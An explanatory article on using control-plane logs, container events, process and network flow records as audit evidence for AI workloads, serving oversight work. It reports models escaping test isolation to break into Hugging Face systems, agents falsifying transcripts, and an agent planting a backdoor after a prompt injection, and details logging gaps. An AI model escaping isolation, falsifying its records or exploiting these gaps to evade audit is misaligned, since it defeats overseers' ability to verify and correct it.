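# Infrastructure records as evidence in audits of AI workloads

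## What infrastructure records are and what an audit asks of them

Infrastructure records are the logs and measurements that a data centre's systems make of the jobs they run, such as which account asked for a server, when a program started, how much data crossed the network and how much power a chip drew. Data-centre operators keep them mostly to bill customers and find faults. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) want them to test a company's claims without relying on the AI software's own logs. A company may claim, for example, that a certain job only answers users' questions, or that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by running commands and calling other software) stayed within its instructions.

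The job is usually called a workload, whether it is training a model, serving one to users or running an agent in an evaluation. Following a workload from the request onwards is the easiest way to see what evidence it leaves behind.

### How an AI job runs

A data centre for AI holds many servers, or nodes. Each node has several accelerators, which are chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. Linked nodes form a cluster. To run a job, a user sends a request to the cluster's control plane, which carries out requests to create, change or delete resources. In Kubernetes, open-source software for running clusters, the request goes to the API server, which stores the cluster's state in a database.

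The user requests one or more pods, each a group of containers that run together on one node. The Kubernetes scheduler then assigns each pod to a node. It filters out nodes that cannot meet the pod's requirements, such as those with too few free GPUs, then scores the rest and picks the one with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie. It notifies the API server of its choice, so the placement passes through the control plane, as the request did.

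On the chosen node, a supervising program called the kubelet makes sure that the pod's containers run, and a container runtime starts and stops them. A container is an isolated package of software and its files. It starts from an image, which holds the code, the libraries that the code needs and some default settings. The Kubernetes documentation page *Containers* tells engineers not to change the code of a running container, but to build a new image and start a new container from it. When engineers follow this rule, a change of program produces a new image and a new container start, which helps an auditor. The rule is only a convention, though, and people with the right access can enter a running container and change what it does. The image's name then does not reliably show what the GPUs are doing.

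Once the containers run, they load a model and any data they need from storage into the GPUs' memory. A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. The training job passes a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), measures the error, works backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass), updates the weights and repeats. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Serving a model, or inference, needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. Developers also fine-tune models by training them further on a smaller set of data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, treat fine-tuning as a separate stage of a model's life, but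 it also changes the weights, so an auditor looking for undeclared training will want to know about it.

Training also has distinctive patterns of storage and network use. At intervals the job writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the state of the training run, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. When a job runs on several nodes, the GPUs must repeatedly combine their results over the network, and all of them wait for the slowest. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in question, gives the example of a job that, three days into its run, loses throughput for six hours because of one deteriorating network link, while GPU utilisation stays normal.

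Training is clearly distinct from inference because it changes the model weights in the GPU's memory, but ordinary infrastructure records do not show whether weights are changing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers monitoring memory for such changes, and rates the idea as medium feasibility and less than three years away. Until such monitoring exists, auditors have to infer training from its side effects.

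### The records

Five kinds of record cover most of the path that a job takes.

| Record | Who or what produces it | Typical fields | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-plane log | The API server of the cluster or cloud | Account, time, action, resource, whether the request succeeded | Who asked for this job, and what did they ask for? |
| Container event | The kubelet and the container runtime on each node | Container, image, node, time of start, entry, stop or deletion | What software ran, where and for how long? |
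| Flow record | Network equipment, or the cloud's virtual network | Two addresses, ports, protocol, times, volume | Which machines exchanged data, and how much? |
| Storage access log | The storage service | Account, file name, read or write, size, time | What did the job read, and what did it save? |
| Accelerator telemetry | The GPU and its driver, through monitoring software on the node | Utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds | How hard did the chips work, and in what pattern? |

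Many of these records already exist. Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers routinely hold billing data (the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use) and cluster-level readings such as power consumption and the network bandwidth in use between nodes. Some also collect readings from individual GPUs. Providers typically cannot, by design, inspect the customer's code, data or training settings.

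Nobody designed these records for audits. NVIDIA advises operators to keep a short list of measurements, each tied to a repair that somebody can make, to remove signals that nobody uses, and to add to the list only when an incident exposes a gap. That is good advice for an on-call engineer, but it means that the record an auditor most needs may never have existed, for innocent reasons.

### The application trace and the semantic gap

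The obvious source for what an AI system did is the application trace, in which the AI application logs its prompts, model outputs and tool calls (requests by the model to run a command or use another program), with their timing. The trace of a single agent run is called a transcript, and it contains the run's messages, reasoning and tool calls in order. A transcript is far easier to read than a flow record, and for many questions it is the better source.

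Auditors have two reasons to want a record other than the application's own trace. First, the application's developer decides what it logs, so a gap in the trace may reflect a choice, an oversight or an attempt to conceal something. Second, tool calls can set off activity that the trace never captures. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape application-level logging.

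The workload may also be able to alter its own trace. This worry used to be fairly theoretical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got around the controls isolating them during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale.

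Infrastructure records have the opposite weakness. They show actions and very little of what the actions were for. Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap and illustrate it with an agent whose task is to tidy up some code. While searching for documentation, the agent reads a web page with a malicious instruction in it, follows the instruction and plants a backdoor in the code. An application-level monitor might record a successful tool call to run a script. A system-level monitor would record a shell process writing to a file. Both entries are accurate, and neither reveals that a harmless request has turned into sabotage. (A trace that kept the full text of the web page would let a reader find the instruction, but whether to keep it is again the developer's choice.)

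*AgentSight* presents a tool for joining the two kinds of record and calls system events without the model's instructions "meaningless noise". That is close to true when the goal is to find out what an agent was trying to do, but it seems too strong for an audit. If a process wrote to a file at 14:02 and the transcript contains no such write, the auditor has learned something important about the transcript, even without knowing what the write was for.

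### Five tests for a record

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to believe a company's records. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires enough relevant and reliable evidence, and states that more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Collecting more log lines from a machine that the suspect controls therefore does not make them reliable.

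AS 1105 deals with financial statements, but its concerns can be applied to infrastructure records through five tests: coverage, attribution, timing, integrity and independence.

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that a record captures, and it determines how much an auditor can infer from an empty log. If flow records cover every link out of a cluster, the absence of a large transfer is good evidence that none took place, but it is weak evidence if the records cover only a sample of the traffic. Similarly, AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over that information.

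Attribution links a recorded action to the person, job or agent that caused it. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a guide to monitoring AI data centres, relies on timestamps, resource identifiers and trace identifiers to connect signals and assign them to a tenant, a customer who rents part of the data centre. An auditor can use these records to trace an action to an account, but several people or agents may share one account, or one person may hold several. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a verifier should assume that the many apparent customers of a cloud may all be working for a single actor.

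To put events from two records in order, an auditor also needs clocks that agree and entries close enough together in time. Heim and colleagues note that providers bill for on-demand nodes in units ranging from seconds to hours, while Rahman and Tajdari took a reading from each GPU once a second. An hourly bill cannot show whether a burst of computation came before or after somebody saved a file, but one-second readings probably can, unless the two machines' clocks have drifted apart by more than a second.

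A record has integrity if nobody has altered or deleted any of it since the system made it. Financial auditing has recently become stricter about this. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to them (PCAOB, 2025). Under AS 1105, they must find out how the company received and kept the information, and either test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls against modification. An AI auditor faces the same problem when a cloud provider's log arrives through the provider's customer, who could have altered it.

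A record is independent if the party or workload under audit could not have reached the system that makes it or the place that holds it. Independence is different from integrity, because a company can write false entries into a log and then store it so securely that nobody can change them. AS 1105 ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained second-hand. If two sources conflict, it requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit.

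### Who might mislead whom

How independent a record is depends on who is auditing whom, so the same GPU reading can be strong evidence in one audit and nearly worthless in another.

When a company checks its own agents, it runs the infrastructure and wants the truth, so the party that might mislead it is the workload. Records from the control plane or the network are useful as long as the agent's container isolates it from them, because the agent should then have no way to tamper with them. Such a check can satisfy the company but will do little to assure anyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, does not consider internal audit departments independent enough to give credible assurance on their own.

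A cloud provider that checks a tenant takes the technical readings itself. Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which the provider verifies the tenant's identity, collects a declaration of what the hardware is for, runs an automated classifier on the readings to see whether they fit the declaration, and follows up where the classifier's confidence is low. The tenant might lie in the declaration or disguise the job. According to Rahman and Tajdari, such a tenant controls its own software, but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that divides a machine among customers) or the hardware. Through that software, the tenant can influence what the GPU does and therefore what the readings show.

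That advantage disappears when an outside body, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, checks a data centre's operator, because the operator controls the whole software stack, including the software that makes the records. Rahman and Tajdari say their results apply in this case only if the hardware prevents the operator from switching off or falsifying the readings.

The four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* differ in what the audit has to rule out. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they gather direct evidence over months, including records of how the company allocated its computing power, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At level 3, they aim to catch most concealment through continuous monitoring and a full accounting of computing power, but still assume that the monitoring works as intended.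 At level 4, they must assume that a well-resourced company will cheat if it can, so they need tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and hardware that can attest to its own state. According to the paper, level 4 was infeasible as of January 2026.

The same firm can be both cloud provider and AI developer. Heim and colleagues observe that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with data centre operators. When the provider and the developer are the same firm, the provider's check on its tenant is in effect a self-assessment, and an outsider should give it about as much weight as any other self-assessment.

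### A job on sixteen GPUs

Suppose a job is running on two servers with eight H200 GPUs each. The H200 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip that has 141 GB of memory, according to Rahman and Tajdari. The party running the job has declared that the job serves a seven-billion-parameter language model to users, but the auditor suspects that the job is training the model.

The hardware order does not show whether the party is serving the model or fine-tuning it. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up 14 GB, so any one of the sixteen GPUs could hold the whole model about ten times over. A busy service might well run a copy on every GPU, but a developer could also use the same two servers to fine-tune the model. Most of the records that could distinguish the two uses are held by the cloud provider if the party is a tenant, while a party that owns the data centre holds all of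 them itself.

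## Control-plane logs and container events

The evidence about the sixteen-GPU job begins with the request that created it. On a Kubernetes cluster, the API server can log the requests it handles, including those from people, applications and the control plane. Kubernetes' official guide, *Auditing*, calls this an audit log, though its everyday readers are administrators and security staff.

### One audit record, field by field

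Suppose the party submitted the job as a Deployment, an object that tells Kubernetes to keep a set number of identical pods running. The API server's record of that request might hold the values below, which are invented. The fields come from the version 1.36 edition of Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*.

| Field | Value for the job | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | `deploy-bot` | The account whose credential the API server checked |
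| `verb` | `create` | The action |
| `objectRef` | Deployment `chat-7b` | The object that the request concerns |
| `sourceIPs` | One internal address | The addresses that the request came through |
| `userAgent` | A command-line tool | The client software, as it describes itself |
| `requestReceivedTimestamp` | 09:14:07.218334 | When the request reached the API server |
| `annotations` | `allow` | Notes from the server's plug-ins, including whether the account had permission |
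| `responseStatus` | 201 (created) | The outcome |
| `requestObject` | The job's specification | The content of the request |

The account name is one of the more reliable fields, because the API server fills it in after checking a credential. But `deploy-bot` is a service account, an identity for software, so the auditor still has to find the person who told that software to act. If one account acts on behalf of another, the record includes both names.

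The source addresses are weaker evidence. A client can set all of them except the last to any value, and the last may belong to a proxy that forwards everyone's requests. The client also supplies its own description in `userAgent`, which "must not be trusted", according to the Kubernetes documentation. An auditor can use both fields for leads but shouldn't base a finding on them.

The decision field is useful because the API server can log requests it refuses as well as those it allows. If an agent requested access to another team's data and the server refused, the log can show the attempt even though nothing in the cluster changed.

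The specification in `requestObject` is what the client sent. Before the API server stores an object, it fills in default values and passes the request through admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can reject or alter the request. A company might use one to replace an outdated image or add a storage volume to every job. The auditor therefore needs `responseObject`, the object that the server returned, to see what the cluster was told to run.

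After `deploy-bot` created the Deployment, controllers, which are programs inside the control plane, sent the requests that created the pods. The records of those requests therefore show a controller's account instead of `deploy-bot`. To trace a pod back to `deploy-bot`, the auditor follows the ownership references that Kubernetes keeps in each object, from the pod up to the Deployment, and then looks up who created the Deployment.

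### The four audit levels

How much of this the API server writes down depends on a policy file, which assigns one of four levels to each kind of request:

- At `None`, the server logs nothing.
- At `Metadata`, it logs the account, time, action, object and decision, but leaves out the content. The auditor would learn that `deploy-bot` created something called `chat-7b`.
- At `Request`, it adds the specification as the client sent it, with the image and the number of GPUs.
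- At `RequestResponse`, it also adds the object that it sent back.

The server compares each request with the policy's rules in order and applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, the level is `None`. If the operator supplies no policy file, the server logs no audit events.

The example policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs pods at `RequestResponse`, but it has no specific rule for Deployments or for Jobs (objects that run a task to completion), so a catch-all rule logs both at `Metadata`. Under this policy, the record that names `deploy-bot` lacks the specification, and the records with the pods' full specifications name a controller instead. An auditor needs both kinds of record to identify who submitted the workload and what it was specified to run.

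When a client patches an existing object, the request contains a list of edits, such as "set the number of parallel tasks to 0". An auditor working from `Request`-level logs has to find the earlier version of the object and apply the edits to it to see the resulting object.

The log can also lose entries. When the API server writes to a local file, by default it delays each response until it has processed the audit event. When it sends events to an outside service, by default it holds up to 10,000 of them in a buffer and drops some if new ones arrive faster than it can send them. The server counts events lost to export errors, and an auditor should ask for that count along with the log.

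### Cloud API logs

If the party rents its servers, the cloud provider also has a lower-level log of requests to rent servers, create storage and change permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps this log through its CloudTrail service.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes version 1.11 of the format. Its fields largely match those in Kubernetes logs: the identity, the action, the service and region, the source address, the request parameters, and the response or error. However, the main CloudTrail timestamp records when a request was completed, whereas Kubernetes records when the request arrived and when it reached its current stage. An auditor who merges the two logs without accounting for this difference could put events that happened close together in the wrong order.

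A sample AWS record shows that a user opened a session at 21:11:57 without multi-factor authentication and used a command-line tool at 21:17:28 to start two servers, which the record identifies individually. A similar record for the sixteen-GPU job would show when its two servers were started and link them to an account, but it would not show what software was on them.

CloudTrail separates management events from data events. Management events are operations that create, change or delete resources, or alter who may use them. Data events are operations on or inside a resource, such as reading one stored file, and there are usually far more of them. AWS's *Logging data events* states that CloudTrail does not log data events by default and charges extra for them. It lists calls to the code interpreters and browsers that agents use on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, as data events.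 A company could therefore run agents on Bedrock for months and have no CloudTrail record of those calls, without having hidden anything.

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every account automatically has an unalterable record of its management events from the past 90 days. A search covers only one account and one region at a time, so an auditor who suspects that several accounts belong to the same actor has to search each one and merge the results.

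Google Cloud makes a similar distinction. Its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that customers cannot turn off the log of administrative actions, such as creating a virtual machine or changing permissions. Its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* lists data-access logs as off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. On both clouds, an auditor can expect to find out who created a machine, within the retention period, but not what data anyone read.

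When one account uses a resource that another account owns, such as an encryption key, CloudTrail can send each account its own record of the action, with a shared identifier. An auditor with access to the owner's copy can check it against the copy supplied by the account that used the resource. CloudTrail can also deliver a record late or correct it afterwards, and it marks these records with the reason. A log exported minutes after an incident may be incomplete because of such delays alone.

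### Batch schedulers

Many clusters that train models use a batch scheduler, which holds jobs in a queue and starts each one when enough hardware is free. SchedMD's Slurm is a common choice. According to Slurm's accounting guide, administrators can configure it to record every job in a text file or a database, so an auditor should not assume that the record exists.

Where the accounting record exists, it is compact. ManKier's *sacct*, a copy of the manual for Slurm's reporting command, describes one entry for the whole job and further entries for its steps, with status and exit codes shown by default. SchedMD lists fields including the account, the number of nodes and the other resources that Slurm allocated, which can include GPUs if the administrator has configured Slurm to track them. For the running example, the record might show two nodes, sixteen GPUs and a single step that ran across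 both nodes for 61 hours.

That record is good evidence of what the scheduler set aside for the job but poor evidence of what the job did with it, since users choose their own job names and a job can hold GPUs without using them. NVIDIA lists idle allocated GPUs among the problems operators should monitor, so they are presumably common enough to cost money.

### Container events

Once the scheduler has assigned a pod to a node, the kubelet and the container runtime on that node run its containers. The kubelet updates the pod's status through the API server and also posts cluster events there, which are short messages that it has, for example, fetched an image or started a container. Cluster events are separate from audit events. According to the documentation of OKD, a community version of Kubernetes, each new event must name the component that reported it, such as the kubelet.

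The most valuable item in the pod's status is the image digest. People usually refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as `chat-server:stable`, but anyone with the right access can later attach the same tag to a different image. The digest is a long number computed from the image's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different digest. An auditor who has the digest and can get a copy of the image can recompute the number to confirm that they are inspecting the software the container started from. If the owner has deleted the image, the auditor can only compare the digest with others, such as the one from an earlier job.

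An image digest alone does not establish what a job ran, because the job's specification can override the image's default command and the program can download more code after it starts. A general-purpose image with a standard machine-learning library is equally suitable for serving and training.

The pod's status also gives the time when each container started and, if it stopped, its exit code. By convention, 0 means the program finished without an error. A code of 137 usually means the operating system killed it, often because it ran out of memory. Exit codes can help an auditor tell training from inference. An inference server normally runs until somebody stops it, and it can return 0 if it shuts down cleanly on request, so the auditor also needs to check the control-plane log for that request. If a supposed server ends with code 0 after 61 hours and the log contains no request to stop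 it, it looks more like a training run that reached its last step.

If a container in a Deployment stops, the kubelet starts a new one in the same pod and adds one to the restart count. No client has to request this. The new container starts from the image, so it can't see any files the old one saved outside a mounted volume. Kubernetes shows the details of only the most recent stop, so after three crashes in a night, the status may cover only the third.

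When someone enters a running container through the API server, the audit log records the request if the audit policy covers it. The record includes the account, the pod and the requested command. If that command is a shell, the record doesn't include anything typed into the shell afterwards.

A cluster can also keep detailed pod records and still lose most of this information. The example policy logs status updates only at the `Metadata` level, so the audit log shows that a node updated the pod's status at 21:40 but omits the digest, exit code and restart count. Deleting the pod removes its status, so these details survive only if another system has copied them.

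### Processes on the host

Monitoring on the server itself can fill in what happened after somebody opened a shell. A program has to ask the operating system's kernel whenever it wants to start another program, open a file or connect to another machine. These requests are system calls. Linux has an audit facility that can log them with the time, the user, the process and the parent process, and for a new program it can also log the command line. Security tools add the container that the process belongs to. (AgentSight works at this level too, and adds the agent's traffic with its model.)

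Suppose someone opens a shell in one of the running example's pods. The Kubernetes log contains one entry for the session. A process log could show that the shell then started Python with a file called `finetune.py`, and that this process opened forty files in a dataset folder. The auditor can then ask for the script and examine the listed data, since the script's name alone proves nothing. A process log also covers programs that someone starts on the server without going through Kubernetes.

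Auditors often can't get such a log, for three reasons. It is bulky, so operators tend to record only selected calls. Whoever administers the server can usually turn it off. And if a tenant rents a virtual machine, the processes run under the tenant's operating system, where the provider normally can't see them without the tenant's cooperation.

An auditor can also learn little about the arithmetic from system calls. Work reaches the GPU through its driver, and an auditor can't tell a forward pass from a backward pass in a log of calls to the driver. A Python process that has a serving function and a training function in memory can switch from one to the other without starting a new program.

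### What the records establish about the job

If these records are complete, the auditor can get the account from the `create` record, and the image, the number of GPUs and the node from the pod records. The auditor can also tell which GPUs each pod used, because each pod asked for eight GPUs and each server has exactly eight, so each pod had a whole server. Matching a pod to readings from a particular GPU can be hard when the pod uses only part of a server, because Kubernetes specifications ask for a number of GPUs and leave the choice of individual chips to the node.

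The specification also lists the storage volumes mounted in each pod, but this list may not cover all the data a program used, because the program can fetch other data over the network. Permissions are harder to establish. The specification names the service account that the pod runs under, but separate objects define what that account may do, and somebody may have created them long before the job. The auditor needs either the log from when they were created or a saved copy of the permissions as they stood while the job was running. Later changes to the Deployment are easier to follow, because each edit made through the API server is a new request that the audit log can capture.

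Auditors have to use judgement to decide whether these records indicate serving or training. Some parts of a specification are more typical of one than of the other.

| Part of the specification | Would fit serving | Would point to training |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | A Deployment, which keeps pods running indefinitely | A Job, which runs to completion |
| GPUs per pod | One, in sixteen independent pods | Eight, in two pods that must start together |
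| Start command | An inference server that listens for requests | A launcher for a fixed group of cooperating processes |
| Storage | Model weights, read-only | A dataset, plus a large volume that the pods can write to |
| Network set-up | A load balancer that spreads users' requests | Addresses through which the pods find each other |
| Number of pods | Rises and falls with demand | Fixed |

None of these signs is conclusive. A company that runs a model over ten million stored documents is doing inference, but would probably submit the work as a Job with no load balancer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, often uses an inference server to generate the attempts, so a training run can include everything listed in the serving column.

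Suppose `chat-7b` is a Deployment with a load balancer, a start command that launches an inference server, and model weights mounted read-only. It has two pods with eight GPUs each, and both can write to a two-terabyte volume. Most of this fits the declaration. The model fits on one GPU, so the eight per pod need explaining, though each pod may run eight copies. The writable volume might hold logs or checkpoints. The audit log shows that an engineer's account opened a shell in one of the pods at 22:05 on the third evening and kept it open for 40 minutes. There is no process log. The auditor has good reasons to look further but not yet enough evidence for a finding.

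The specification also carries the label `purpose: serving`. A label is short text that the submitter attaches to an object so that people and software can find it. Kubernetes checks the text's format but not whether it is true. The label therefore only repeats the party's declaration and should add nothing to the auditor's confidence. The label's history can be more informative. If the audit log showed that someone added the label the day after the auditor announced a visit, the auditor would want to know why.

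### Where the records run out

The simplest problem is that cluster events expire quickly. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* states that the API server in version 1.35 keeps them for one hour by default. Platform9's *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins*, a support page from a company that manages clusters, explains that the limit reduces the load on the cluster's database. StarlingX's *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased*, a bug report from an open-source cloud project, says an hour is too short even for engineers to work out what happened. Kubernetes released version 1.37 on 26 August 2026, and its default may differ. Operators can also set their own limit, so the auditor has to check the setting on the cluster being audited.

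Operators can avoid the loss by copying events elsewhere as they arrive. NVIDIA's reference design for AI data centres keeps live monitoring data for one to two weeks and an archive for months to years. Operators set a separate retention limit for the audit log. Under a US defence security rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set* (2025), a cluster fails if it keeps this log for less than 30 days or has no retention setting. A log kept for only 30 days would no longer contain the `create` record of a service that has been running for months.

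Other records never existed because nobody turned them on. This is true of data events on AWS and can be true of the Kubernetes audit log. On Amazon EKS, a service in which AWS runs the control plane for the customer, AWS does not send control-plane logs to the customer's log store by default. The customer has to enable each type and pay to store it. A missing log of this kind is weak evidence of concealment, but it would be much stronger if the management events showed that somebody had turned the log off the week before.

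Shared identities make it hard to tell who made a request in any of the logs described here, because a control plane authenticates a credential but can't identify who is using it. If a company's release software submits every job as `deploy-bot`, every job is recorded under that name, regardless of who started it. In Kubernetes, pods that don't specify a service account get the default one for their namespace (a named division of the cluster), so unrelated jobs can end up sharing an identity unintentionally. AI agents make the problem worse because, when an engineer lets an agent use the engineer's credentials, the log attributes the agent's requests to the engineer.

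An auditor can sometimes tell apart the users of a shared account afterwards. The release software may have its own log of who approved each job, and Kubernetes can issue short-lived credentials tied to a single pod, which can let the auditor identify the pod from the audit record. Giving each job and each agent its own account beforehand is far better. If an agent has to act for a person, the platform can log in as the agent and then act on the person's behalf, so that the Kubernetes record contains both names.

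Some actions in a cluster bypass the API server. The Kubernetes documentation warns that its audit log does not cover requests made directly to the kubelet or to the cluster's database, and that someone with access to the container runtime on a node can start containers there. A well-configured cluster closes these routes to ordinary users. The kubelet allows anonymous access by default, and although most Kubernetes providers change that setting, an auditor should check it. The cluster's operator can use any of these routes, so in an audit of the operator, the control-plane log can show that certain jobs ran, but it can't show that no others did. An auditor can partly check for unlogged jobs by comparing the pods that the API server lists with the processes on each node, if the list of processes comes from a source other than the operator's own tools.

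A program can change what it does without making a new request to the control plane, and this gap is the hardest to close. It often arises in ordinary work. A researcher may start a notebook server, a program for running code from a web browser, and use it for a month. The control-plane log then contains one request to create a pod and no record of the hundreds of experiments that followed. Ray, a popular framework for distributed AI work, can accept jobs through its own interface once its pods are running, so Kubernetes may record only a long-lived group of pods and not the jobs inside it. Even a simple inference server may read its settings from an editable file.

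If the two `chat-7b` pods stopped answering users at 22:10 and started training, the control-plane log could look the same as if they had kept serving, but the traffic between the two servers would probably look different.

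## Network flow records

Traffic between the two `chat-7b` servers travels as packets, small blocks of data that each carry the sender's and receiver's addresses. A flow record summarises a group of packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. Machines use port numbers to direct packets to the right program, and the protocol is the set of rules that both machines follow, such as TCP. The recording equipment counts the packets and bytes in each group over a fixed interval and writes one record per group, without the packets' contents. A connection that lasts an hour therefore produces many records, and the replies form a separate flow with the addresses swapped.

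### AWS's flow logs

AWS's *Flow log records* lists fourteen fields in the default format. If one of the two servers sent the model's weights to an outside address, one of the resulting records might contain the invented values below. The example omits the format version and the account.

| Field | Value | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|
| `interface-id` | Server A's network interface | Where AWS recorded the traffic |
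| `srcaddr`, `dstaddr` | One internal address, one outside address | The two ends |
| `srcport`, `dstport` | 49761, 443 | The two ports (443 is usual for encrypted web traffic) |
| `protocol` | 6 | TCP |
| `packets`, `bytes` | 5 million, 7.5 billion | The totals for the interval |
| `start`, `end` | 22:51:00, 22:52:00 | The first and last packet in the interval |
| `action` | `ACCEPT` | Whether the network's rules let the traffic through |
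| `log-status` | `OK` | Whether logging worked |

By default, AWS sums traffic over intervals of up to ten minutes, but customers can choose one minute instead. For servers built on Nitro, AWS's virtualisation system, the interval is always a minute or less. The recorded start and end times can be up to 60 seconds later than when the packet crossed the interface, so these records could show the time of a 22:10 change in traffic only to within a minute or two.

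In the last field, AWS writes `NODATA` when no traffic crossed the interface during the interval, and an auditor can use this as evidence that nothing moved. It writes `SKIPDATA` when it failed to capture the traffic, for example because its own systems were over capacity. An auditor should treat a `SKIPDATA` line as a gap in the log, and a single line can represent many missing flows.

AWS keeps a flow log only if the customer creates one, and the customer can choose which fields it records. Optional fields include the direction of the traffic and the name of the AWS service at the other end. An auditor who arrives later has to work with the fields the customer chose.

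### DNS logs, proxy logs and packet captures

A flow record contains numerical addresses, and thousands of websites can share one address. The website's name is often in a DNS log. Programs use DNS, the internet's directory, to turn a name into an address, and the log typically holds the name, the time and the machine that made the request. A lookup doesn't prove that a connection followed, though, and a program that already has the address doesn't need to look it up.

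Some host tools also record which process made each lookup. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company computers, describes how Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, can do this. A security team could then search for any process that looked up a language-model service and then started a shell. AI servers mostly run Linux, so an auditor would need an equivalent tool there.

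A proxy is a server that makes connections on other machines' behalf. Its log can include the account, the full web address and the size of each transfer. For encrypted traffic, the log usually holds only the site's name and the volume, unless the organisation has set up the proxy to decrypt the traffic.

Full packet capture records all traffic, including any unencrypted content, but it soon becomes impractical at AI data rates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps on links that carry 100 GB to 1 TB per second, and estimates that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in a tenth of a second to ten seconds. It concludes that inspectors would have to sample heavily or process the data as it passes. Operators can keep flow records for months because each record takes up only about a hundred bytes, however much data the flow carried.

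### What flows show about an AI job

Engineers divide data-centre traffic into north-south, which enters or leaves the site, and east-west, which stays between its servers.

North-south flows show which outside services a job contacted. A connection to a model provider's address suggests a program is calling a model, and one to a code repository suggests a download. AWS's *Determining your VPC’s security requirements* gives sample searches an auditor could reuse, including one for the outside addresses that receive the most traffic.

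If `chat-7b` serves users, requests should keep arriving from the load balancer. If they stopped at 22:10 while both servers stayed busy, the auditor would have a fairly strong reason for suspicion, and checking this takes little work. Demand may normally drop at that hour, so the auditor should compare the traffic with earlier evenings.

The volume of data leaving the site can help show whether somebody has copied the model. At two bytes per weight and without compression, the model's weights take up 14 GB, or 112 gigabits. Sending them over a 1 gigabit per second link with no other traffic would take about 112 seconds. If the transfer began on the minute, one-minute records would show 7.5 GB in the first minute and 6.5 GB in the next.

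Ordinary answers to users generate little traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that a streaming service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. At 10,000 tokens a second, the service would send about 0.12 GB a minute, so a minute with 7.5 GB would stand out. Over a day, it would send about 173 GB, and an extra 14 GB could look like an ordinary rise in demand. The auditor should therefore examine traffic minute by minute and by destination.

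### Why training servers exchange gradients

Training should show up in east-west traffic. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. The backward pass gives each GPU its own gradients, which specify how each weight should change. If each GPU applied only its own gradients, the copies would diverge, so at every step the GPUs add their gradients together, in an operation called an all-reduce, and all apply the same result.

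In the simplest version, each GPU sends all its gradients to every other GPU. With 16 GPUs and 14 GB of gradients, each GPU would send 210 GB at every step. Arranging the N GPUs in a ring requires far less traffic. Each GPU divides its gradients, of total size M, into N chunks. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes how NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, exchanges these chunks. In each round, a GPU receives a chunk from the neighbour behind it, adds its own values and forwards the sum to the neighbour ahead. After N − 1 rounds, each GPU holds one chunk summed across all the GPUs. The finished chunks then travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds until every GPU has all of them.

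Each GPU sends one chunk, of size M/N, in each of 2(N − 1) rounds. The total that each GPU sends per step, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) also gives, is therefore:

2 × (N − 1)/N × M

For the sixteen GPUs this is 2 × 15/16 × 14 GB, or about 26 GB per GPU per step. Most of this traffic stays inside the servers. A single flat ring through both servers leaves each server at only one point, so only one GPU's traffic, about 26 GB per step, leaves each server.

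NCCL can also use a hierarchical scheme, which first combines the gradients inside each server and then exchanges only the combined result between servers. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives the corresponding term for this traffic, where N is the number of servers instead of GPUs. For two servers, the term is 2 × 1/2 × 14 GB, or 14 GB per server per step.

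These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The gradients use two bytes per weight. At four bytes, every figure doubles.
- The job trains all the weights. Developers often fine-tune a small set of added weights instead, and if those amount to 1% of the model, the 26 GB shrinks to about 0.26 GB.
- The GPUs don't compress their gradients, and each holds a complete copy of the model. Some jobs split the weights among GPUs to save memory, but according to *MonkeyTree* (2026) their traffic is still proportional to the size of the model.
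- The servers exchange gradients at every step.

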